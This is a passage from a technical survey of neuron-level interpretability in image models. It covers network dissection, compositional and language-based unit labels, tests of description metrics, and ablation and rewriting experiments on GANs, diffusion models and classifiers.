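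Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting how many different concepts had at least one detector in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The longer study placed DenseNet, another deep design, just after ResNet. Depth may help, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count can favour large networks. VGG had the most concepts relative to its number of units. Tripling AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units also produced many more detectors with almost no change in accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

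The number and kind of detectors also depended on the training task. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that had learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

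Accuracy was a poor guide to the number of detectors. The standard scene-trained AlexNet had an accuracy of 50.0%. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, accuracy was 49.2%, and the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, raised accuracy to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes the units more likely to be mixed together during training, since randomly mixing a trained layer's units also removed most of its detectors. Three networks with different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

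A unit's label can change while the unit keeps responding to a similar pattern. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept the same concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. The label may have depended on what contained the unit's pattern in the training photographs.

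The longer study also used the labels to explain individual predictions. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a network's activations to recognise human actions. The score for a class is $\sum_n w_n x_n$, where $x_n$ is unit $n$'s total activation and $w_n$ is its weight, so the unit contributes exactly $w_n x_n$. For one photograph classified as "gardening", the units that contributed most were labelled person, arm, plate and potted plant. These contributions are stronger evidence than an IoU because they concern the output for a particular image. But describing them in words still depends on the labels, and the "plate" unit may have been responding to something else.

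### Units that match several concepts

Dissection gives each unit one label, even if several concepts excite it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed the label to be a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try, so they used beam search, which keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each with one more concept, and repeats.

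They tested this on the 512 units of the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, while a ten-concept formula that included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields scored 0.17. The unit responded to sports grounds in general, of which bullrings are only one kind.

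Some of this improvement is automatic, because the best formula of up to ten concepts can't score lower than the best single concept. The average of 0.099 still leaves much of the units' behaviour unexplained. Beam search may also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) tries to overcome this by counting pixels that belong to one concept separately from pixels that several concepts share.

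Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 40 were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. For 28 of the 88, the words in the formula seemed unrelated but the images shared a visual feature. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that responded to vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Formulas can therefore partly make up for missing concepts, but a person had to identify the shared feature.

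Well-explained units can go with higher or lower accuracy, depending on the network. The scene classifier was more accurate on images that activated well-explained units (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy). A network that judged whether one sentence follows from another was less accurate on inputs that activated such units (a correlation of −0.60). Many of this network's well-explained units responded to shortcuts, such as the word "sleeping" in the second sentence, which often goes with a contradiction in the training data.

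### Descriptions without a fixed list of labels

A formula can only combine labels that already exist. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that Broden lacks. Later methods describe units in ordinary language, and *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. MILAN (2022) uses a captioning network trained on human annotations, but its descriptions are often too specific. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to match a unit's top images with a large list of possible descriptions, so it needs no outlines. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) captions the image regions that excite a unit, and a language model then summarises the captions.

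Zaigrajew and colleagues' method, LINE, searches for a unit's description by trial and error. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that strongly activate the unit and five chosen at random. A language model uses their scores to propose a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on these becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept based on the best three. The highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". Zaigrajew and colleagues report that, on average, 25% of the concepts LINE found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

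The search is a form of activation maximisation that changes words instead of pixels, and it has a similar weakness. A unit that responds to all dogs may respond as strongly to pictures of "a wet black Labrador" as to pictures of "a dog", so the score doesn't favour the broader description.

### Labels based only on the strongest activations

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed that a unit's strongest activations can be misleading. They ran ImageNet through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. For one unit in a fully connected layer, 59 of the top 60 images were monarch butterflies, so the unit easily met the 75% standard for an object detector. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

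Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in more of the other images. At the threshold that best balanced missed monarchs against false positives, more than 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. This figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because monarchs are so rare. Letting through just 10% of the other photographs would admit about 72,000 images. The unit clearly responds more strongly to butterflies, but its activation alone isn't enough to identify one.

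Gale and colleagues also examined the units with the highest dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. Images of buses activated these units more than other images did on average, but none of the three units met the 75% standard, and one had no photographs from the bus classes among its top 60. The comparison is slightly biased against dissection because each ImageNet photograph has only one class label, so a bus in the background of a street scene would not count.

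One remedy is to describe the weaker activations too. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) calculates the IoU separately for different ranges of activation, so a unit could have one formula for its peak responses and another for its moderate ones. Another remedy is to give the labelling model contrastive examples, as *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) does for convolutional units and sparse autoencoder features.

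### Testing the descriptions

A score for descriptions of units should penalise wrong ones, but Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common scores don't. For example, a unit might respond to two dogs and a cat but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo, so that its correct description is "pet". If raters see only the images that activate the unit, "animal" scores as well as "pet" because all three images show animals. "Dog" also scores as well if raters see only images that match the description, because both dogs activate the unit. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so it does penalise the wrong descriptions.

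Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The first randomly removes half of a correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both tests. They applied the tests to vision and language models and to idealised units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every version. The table gives the share of real units for which the score fell.

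| Metric | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit the description | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Of 18 metrics, five passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Eleven failed at least one, and two gave inconclusive results. The failures came mainly from rare concepts, where most images neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these images dominate some metrics. Passing both tests does not guarantee that a metric is good. In a further comparison on units with known functions, correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones.

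The first row of the table is roughly what Bau and colleagues' raters measured when they judged the 15 strongest patches. Some of the labels accepted in the fifth layer, where the acceptance rate was 71%, may therefore be too broad. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) instead estimates how well a description fits across all inputs. It chooses the most informative images to show raters, which costs about 30 times less than choosing images uniformly at random.

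A label can also depend on which images the researcher used to find it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats labelling as learning in reverse, where the unit's function is known and the task is to find the concept it matches. As in ordinary learning, a concept that fits well on one set of images may fit poorly on another. The paper's method limits how large this difference can be and returns a set of candidate concepts with a statistical guarantee. When several concepts fit almost equally well, a set reports the result more accurately than a single label.

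Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four current methods, including INVERT, which builds logical formulas from labelled images. They used an automatic benchmark called CoSy, which generates pictures of a description and checks whether they activate the unit more than control images do. Its AUC score is 1 if they always do and 0.5 if they do no better than chance. They also measured the correlation between a unit's activations on images and how well those images matched its label according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. These are the averages for 100 units of ResNet-50:

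| Method | AUC, ImageNet | Correlation, ImageNet | AUC, Places | Correlation, Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 0.081 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.84 | 0.057 |

The descriptions look nearly perfect by AUC, but CoSy's form of AUC is one of the metrics that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' test for overly narrow descriptions. In that test, the score fell for only 53% of units when half the labels were missing. LINE also has an advantage on this benchmark because it chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures excite the unit. Describe-and-Dissect does better than LINE on the scene network when scored by correlation, which passed both tests.

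All the correlations are very low. A value of 0.081 means that the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's activation. SigLIP's judgements are imperfect, so the true match is probably somewhat better. These averages suggest that even the best current descriptions predict little of what a typical unit does across ordinary images, though they don't show what share of the descriptions is wrong.

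## Switching units off and on in image generators

In GAN dissection, Bau and colleagues first matched units to objects in the generated images. Even a perfect label would not establish how a unit affects the network's output, so they then ablated or inserted those units to see whether the objects disappeared or appeared.

### Matching units to the generated image

Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, whose generator and discriminator gain new layers during training. Each generator had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as kitchens or churches. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which extends the work, reports that the generator turns 512 random numbers into an image 256 pixels wide. Its fourth layer has 512 units, each with an 8-by-8 feature map, so one position in that layer corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

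No one has drawn outlines on a generated image, so a separate segmentation network supplies them. It can recognise 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials. The method scores units by IoU, as in the dissection of classifiers, but instead of always keeping the top 0.5% of activations, it chooses a threshold for each pair of unit $u$ and concept $c$:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(\text{unit's region};\ \text{concept's region})}{H(\text{unit's region},\ \text{concept's region})}$$

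The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing whether a pixel lies in the unit's region reduces uncertainty about whether it belongs to the concept. The joint entropy $H$ is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if the regions are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 units matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, one unit matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29, and 65 units in the same layer matched sofas.

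In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Many units in layers 4 to 7 did, and from layer 10 onwards the units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In a scene classifier, by contrast, most object units are in the last convolutional layers. This difference makes sense because a generator works in the opposite direction, turning a layout into pixels at the end. A "table unit" in a generator can't be detecting a table, because the unit is active before the picture exists.

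The labels from dissection often differed from the words people used for the same units. In the labelling check on the living-room generator, only 104 of the 154 confident automatic labels matched the word people had used. Most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "curtain" for "window". Raters accepted nearly all of them, but the difference between a curtain and a window matters when choosing which units to switch off to remove windows.

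Even a correctly labelled unit may be only one of several that produce an object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes a window unit in a generator of kitchen images. The unit's peak activation predicted whether an image would contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But some images contained large windows even though the unit had not activated, so other units could evidently produce them too.

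### The average causal effect

To test whether a set of units $U$ causes an object to appear, Bau and colleagues generated two altered versions of each image. In $x_a$ they ablated the units. In $x_i$ they inserted them by setting each to a fixed value $k$, its average activation at places where the object normally appears. The average causal effect on concept $c$ is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

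where $s_c$ marks the pixels that the segmentation network assigns to the concept, and the averages run over random images and locations. To compare rare objects with common ones, they divided by the average amount of the concept in unaltered images.

Suppose that trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, and that three sets of units have these effects:

| Set | Trees after insertion | Trees after ablation | Difference | Divided by 10% |
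|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4% | 26 points | 2.6 |
| B | 11% | 9% | 2 points | 0.2 |
| C | 36% | 10% | 26 points | 2.6 |

Set B has little effect, even if its feature maps match trees well. Sets A and C have the same average causal effect, but only ablating A removes trees. The units in C are enough to produce trees but aren't needed for the ones that normally appear. The removal experiments therefore report the effect of ablation separately.

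Finding the best set is difficult because there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512. The solution is to give every unit a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to intervene on it. If $r$ is the unit's normal activation, partial ablation changes it to $(1-\alpha_u)r$ and partial insertion to $\alpha_u k + (1-\alpha_u)r$. With $r = 2$, $k = 10$ and $\alpha_u = 0.25$, these are 1.5 and 4. The effect now changes smoothly with $\alpha$, so gradient descent can minimise

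$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The second term discourages large interventions. The search starts with each $\alpha_u$ proportional to the unit's IoU, and the researcher then keeps the 20 units with the highest final $\alpha_u$.

### Objects that disappear and objects that remain

Bau and colleagues found that ablating more of the tree units in a generator of church images removed more trees and left the buildings in place. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that, over 10,000 images, ablating the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3%. Because the units were chosen by their labels alone, this is good evidence that at least some of the matching units help to produce trees.

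Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The 2020 study presents this as evidence that the generator had already computed the parts of the building behind the trees. The later layers may instead have filled the gap using activations from neighbouring positions. The pictures fit both explanations, since the final image has to contain something at those pixels.

In conference rooms, ablating 20 units at a time removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were also harder to remove from other kinds of scene, especially bedrooms, and in some images paintings or other similar objects replaced them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty reflects how optional the generator has learned to make each object. A conference room always has chairs but may have no people. They also point out that modern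 building codes require windows in bedrooms.

Redundancy is a simpler explanation. The experiment ablated 20 units for every kind of object to make the results comparable, but objects differ in how many units match them. If 60 units contribute equally to chairs, ablating 20 leaves 40 active, and the chairs may only shrink. Both explanations could be partly right, because training might devote more units to objects that appear in every photograph. Even then, the removal would have failed because of the number of units, not because of a learned rule that the room must have chairs. Ablating larger sets could test this. If the chairs vanished at 60 units and the rest of the room stayed intact, redundancy would be enough to explain the original result.

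Segmentation errors can also make a removal look incomplete. Suppose the segmentation network labels 100 pixels as "chair", but 30 of them are table legs. Removing every real chair would then reduce the chair pixel count by only 70%. The segmentation network used in the 2020 study had a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, so such errors are likely. They probably don't account for the whole result, because Bau and colleagues also describe smaller chairs in the images themselves.

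The segmentation network's errors can be worse in distorted images. It labelled parts of bedrooms generated by an older type of GAN as "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues removed many of these false labels by excluding units whose top-activating images looked least realistic.

### Doors that depend on their surroundings

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their fixed value at a single position in the fourth layer of the church generator. Doors appeared on buildings, particularly where there was already a window, and their size, angle and material suited the wall. The same insertion in the sky or on a tree produced no door.

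In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) then measured how much inserting a door changed each later layer. The change grew until layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. They say that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't suit its surroundings.

This is stronger evidence about context than a list of labels, because the intervention was identical everywhere and only the surroundings differed. But as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how the suppression works. The insertion changes only 20 units, so the other 492 at that position keep the values that would normally produce sky. The later layers may combine a weak signal for a door with a strong one for sky, with no specific mechanism for preventing misplaced doors.

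### Artefact units

Generated images often contain visible faults, or artefacts. To find out whether particular units cause them, Bau and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 images and looked at the ten that most activated each unit in the fourth layer. In about ten minutes, they identified 20 units whose images had obvious artefacts, and they then ablated all of them.

They measured the result with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), on which lower is better. It compares both the average of each image feature and how the features vary together. For a single feature, the distance is

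$$(\mu_g - \mu_t)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_t)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $g$ and $t$ stand for generated and real images. If the means are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations 1 and 2, the result is 4 + 1 = 5. The full version does the same for many features at once.

| | FID | Preferred to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | not applicable |
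| 20 artefact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units rules out the possibility that ablating any 20 units would have improved the images. *On the Units of GANs* gives different figures for the same kind of repair. FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and raters preferred the repaired image 79.0% of the time. In both reports, FID fell by nearly 40%.

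However, the 10,000 generated images used for FID were chosen because they strongly activated the artefact units. These images are the most likely to contain the faults, so the improvement across ordinary output may be much smaller. Bau and colleagues write that the repaired network beats state-of-the-art GANs, but the scores don't support this unless the other networks were scored on images selected in a similar way.

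They also tried to find the faulty units automatically. For each unit, they generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most and calculated their FID. Only ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were among the 20 they had chosen by eye, but that is enough overlap to make the automatic method useful for narrowing the search.

### What a generator leaves out

Dissection can find units for objects that appear in generated images, but it can't find a unit for something the generator never draws. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for missing objects by segmenting 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs and comparing how many pixels each kind of object covered. They summarised the differences with a formula like that of FID, but used pixel counts in place of a network's features. For generators of bedrooms, the scores were:

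| Images compared with photographs | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP, an older type of GAN | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN, a newer type | 22.6 |
| Another sample of photographs | 5.57 |

The last row shows the error from using a limited sample. Progressive GAN produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. StyleGAN matched the photographs better but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

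A low pixel count could mean that the generator left people out or that it drew them too badly for the segmentation network to recognise. To distinguish these cases, Bau and colleagues tried to make the generator reproduce particular photographs. Finding a latent vector for a photograph is difficult in a deep generator, so they searched for activations in an intermediate layer that would make the remaining layers, $G_f$, reproduce it. $G_f$ can draw anything the whole generator can, so if $G_f$ can't reproduce a person, neither can the whole generator.

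The reconstructions left out large human figures entirely rather than distorting them. The search recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly, so it is unlikely to be the cause of failures on photographs. This check is less reliable for images that the generator could make but rarely does, because few of them would appear in a random sample.

### Rewriting a rule

Ablation switches off a unit's output, and the researcher has to repeat it for every image. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) instead changed the generator's weights so that all its future images would follow a new rule, such as showing trees in place of domes.

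They treat a layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key $k$ is the list of activations that enters the layer at one position, and it tends to be similar wherever the same kind of thing appears, such as the top of a tower. The value $v = Wk$ is the pattern of activations that the layer produces in response. To change the value for one key, they add a correction to the weights:

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

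Here $k_*$ is the key to change, and $\Lambda$ determines the new value. The table $C$ records how the components of all the keys vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the correction along directions that other keys use heavily. Every row of the correction is a multiple of the same list of numbers, which makes it a rank-one change.

Take two keys that don't overlap, (1, 0) for domes and (0, 1) for windows, and assume they are equally common. If the weights are

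$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

then the value for domes is the first column, (2, 0), and the value for windows is the second, (1, 3). To change the value for domes to (5, 1), one adds (3, 1) to the first column and leaves the second alone. Keys in a real network do overlap, so a correction affects other objects slightly. Real layers are also nonlinear, so Bau and colleagues find $\Lambda$ by optimisation but keep the same restriction on direction.

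They used a StyleGAN2 generator of churches to compare this method with ordinary retraining. The table gives the share of dome pixels that changed as intended and the visible change elsewhere in the image, as measured by a separate network.

| Method | Dome to spire | Change elsewhere | Dome to tree | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted direction | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
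| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

The restriction made the edits more precise, although fewer than half the dome pixels became trees. Raters found images from the unmodified generator more realistic than the spire edits in 63.8% of comparisons.

Another experiment compared rewriting directly with ablation. The same generator sometimes added text that looked like the watermarks on stock photographs. Bau and colleagues marked the text in ten images, found the units most correlated with it and ablated them. They also made a rank-one change, using one successful removal as the example to follow. These are the numbers of visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

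| Version | Middle of the image | Bottom of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units ablated | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units ablated | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one change | 0 | 0 |

Ablating 60 units failed to remove all the watermarks and began to alter the church, while the rank-one change left the church largely intact. Watermarks appeared in fewer than one image in ten, so they were clearly optional. Their survival weakens the argument that chairs survive ablation because a conference room must have them. The watermarks were hard to remove because of how the generator represented the text across its units.

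Bau and colleagues also changed a relationship between two objects in a Progressive GAN of kitchens, where adding a window normally produced a bright reflection on the table. They chose 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, and swapped the reflections in the examples that the new rule had to fit. After a rank-one change in one layer, adding a window made the reflection dimmer. The relationship can therefore be controlled through a single direction, but the original rule may not have been stored in that layer, because a change there could override a rule computed elsewhere.

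*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapts the method from generators to classifiers, for example to help a network recognise vehicles with wooden wheels.

### Directions in latent space

A researcher can also intervene on the latent vector, the generator's input. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) used a GAN that produced small pictures of clothing. They raised and lowered each of its 100 latent numbers, one at a time, and measured how a classifier's output changed. For each class, only a few numbers had a large effect. They also searched for the best combination by giving every number a weight, much like the search over $\alpha$. On average, the two methods agreed on 75% of the most important numbers.

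*InterFaceGAN* (2020) uses labels to find directions, which are weighted combinations of the latent numbers. To find a direction for smiling, it generates 500,000 faces and scores them with a classifier trained to recognise smiles. It then finds the flat boundary that best separates the latent vectors of the 10,000 highest-scoring faces from those of the 10,000 lowest-scoring. The direction $n$ is perpendicular to this boundary, and adding a positive multiple of it to a latent vector makes the face smile more.

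For a Progressive GAN, such boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the clear examples and over 75% of the remaining faces. This shows that the latent vector contains information about each attribute. Editing the images tests whether moving along the direction changes that attribute. Edits near the boundary worked well, but moving too far produced a different-looking person. The method also found a direction for image quality from 4,000 faces with visible faults. Moving along it corrected some of the faults, as ablating artefact units had done for scenes.

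A direction for one attribute often changes another. If age has direction $n_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and glasses have direction $n_2 = (1, 0)$, adding $n_1$ makes the face older but also more likely to wear glasses. *InterFaceGAN* subtracts the shared part:

$$n_1 - (n_1^{\top} n_2)\,n_2 = (0.6, 0.8) - 0.6\,(1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$$

The new direction changes age without changing the score for glasses, as long as the scores really do vary linearly with the latent vector.

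*GANSpace* (2020) finds directions without labels by using principal component analysis to identify the combinations of numbers that vary most across many generated images. A person then has to look at the edits and decide what each direction does. Much of this work used StyleGAN. StyleGAN first converts the random vector into an intermediate vector, which then controls every level of the generator (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*). Researchers can therefore edit only some layers. One component changed both the angle of the head and the person's apparent gender and identity, but applying it to only the first three layers mostly rotated the head.

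Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that GANSpace produces a wide range of good edits, but many of them change several things at once. They got cleaner edits from independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components. This change is reasonable because the combination that varies most need not correspond to a single visible attribute.

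Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, returned to single channels. StyleGAN2 uses the intermediate vector to compute a style value for each channel, and this value scales the channel's contribution. A face generator has 6,048 of these values for its feature maps. To find what each value controls, Wu and colleagues calculated which pixels would change most if it changed slightly, and compared those pixels with a segmentation of the face. This resembles dissection, but it shows where the channel affects the image, not just where it is active.

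In a face generator, Wu and colleagues found 1,871 channels that each consistently affected one region, mostly clothes or hair. These made up 31% of its channels, compared with 15% in a car generator and 8% in a bedroom generator. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, its shape and whether it had an earring. For 16 of 26 facial attributes, they found at least one channel that could control the attribute by itself. They found none for the other ten, which included looking young and having high cheekbones.

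To compare the methods fairly, Wu and colleagues made each one change the target attribute by the same amount and used classifiers to measure how much other attributes changed. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, StyleSpace edits changed other attributes less than InterFaceGAN and GANSpace edits did. This is evidence that a single unit can have a specific causal role, at least in StyleGAN2 and for attributes that classifiers can recognise. The evidence is weaker for the full list of 1,871 channels, because Wu and colleagues judged by eye whether the most localised ones had a meaningful effect.

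### Interventions on diffusion models

Diffusion models need a different kind of intervention because they don't produce an image in one pass. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion runs the same denoising network many times, with a text prompt guiding each step. An intervention at one step changes the input to the next, so later steps may strengthen or undo its effect. Researchers have also moved from intervening on the network's units to intervening on features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from their activations.

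According to *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), Surkov and colleagues were the first to apply sparse autoencoders to Stable Diffusion models. They recorded how each block that combines image and prompt changes the activations at every position, and expressed those changes as learned features. Each feature has a map across the image, much like a unit's feature map in a GAN. *Concept Acupuncturist* uses such features to erase a chosen concept from the model's output.

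The intervention can also take place before image generation begins. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) alters the network that encodes the prompt, with the aim of removing a particular person's identity from what the model can generate. Changing the sparse features by $\Delta z$ changes the original activations by

$$\Delta h = \Delta z\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\top}$$

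where $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ contains a direction for each feature. If a feature's direction is (0.3, −0.1), lowering the feature by 2 adds (−0.6, 0.2) to the activations. Editing one feature therefore changes many of the network's units together, as a latent direction changes many latent numbers.

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that interpreting a feature doesn't establish that it can control generation. Its method averages representations of the image patches that most activate a feature and compares the average with a text description, so a user can search for a feature by name. It then adds the feature's direction to a chosen area of the image at several strengths, while keeping the other generation settings fixed. As in GAN dissection, the user chooses a feature by its label, then intervenes to test whether the feature has the expected effect.

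## Removing and fixing units in classifiers and text models

Ablating a unit in a GAN changes the generated image. In a classifier, researchers measure the effect of ablation by counting how many more test photographs the network gets wrong. They have mainly wanted to know whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the ones the network depends on. In 2018, two groups ran similar experiments on this question and drew very different conclusions.

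### Selective units and important units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, studied three networks. One was a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), one an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and one a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They scored the class selectivity of each unit as

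$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

They then ablated one unit at a time and measured its importance by how much the network's loss on test images rose. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the MNIST network it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

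The CIFAR-10 figure makes the negative correlation between selectivity and importance look stronger than it is because it combines all the layers. Selectivity rises with depth and ablation does more damage in early layers, so the combined data would show a negative correlation even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early ones, and the later ones showed no relationship. Selectivity therefore doesn't predict importance in deep layers, where most object detectors are, but this doesn't mean that selective units there are unimportant.

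Class selectivity is also a narrow measure of how interpretable a unit is. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A unit that averages 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle is easy to describe, but its selectivity is only (1 − 5/9)/(1 + 5/9), or about 0.29. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which counts information about several classes. But they did not measure selectivity for features such as fur or wheels, and they say it is unclear whether their findings extend to these.

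Their other experiments suggested that networks that rely on single units generalise worse. Networks that memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and data, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that studying them with methods such as activation maximisation may be misleading. The evidence for harm was indirect, since batch normalisation changes much more than selectivity.

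### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show what a unit does. They ablated a unit that responded to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

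These results are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Some classes also improve slightly after an ablation, which makes the overall drop even smaller. Ablating another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

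The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations into as many random directions as it had units, removed one direction at a time, and rotated the rest back. Removing a unit usually did more damage to its worst-affected class than removing a random direction did.

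They agreed with Morcos and colleagues that selective units matter less to overall accuracy, but found that removing a more selective unit caused a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class. They trained a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would hurt most, based on how well the unit matched labelled concepts. The classifier was right for 38.67% of the units in two networks it had not been trained on, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units.

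Removing several units did more damage. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose ablation most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also compared overall and class-specific performance, and found that the effect of ablation varied greatly with depth.

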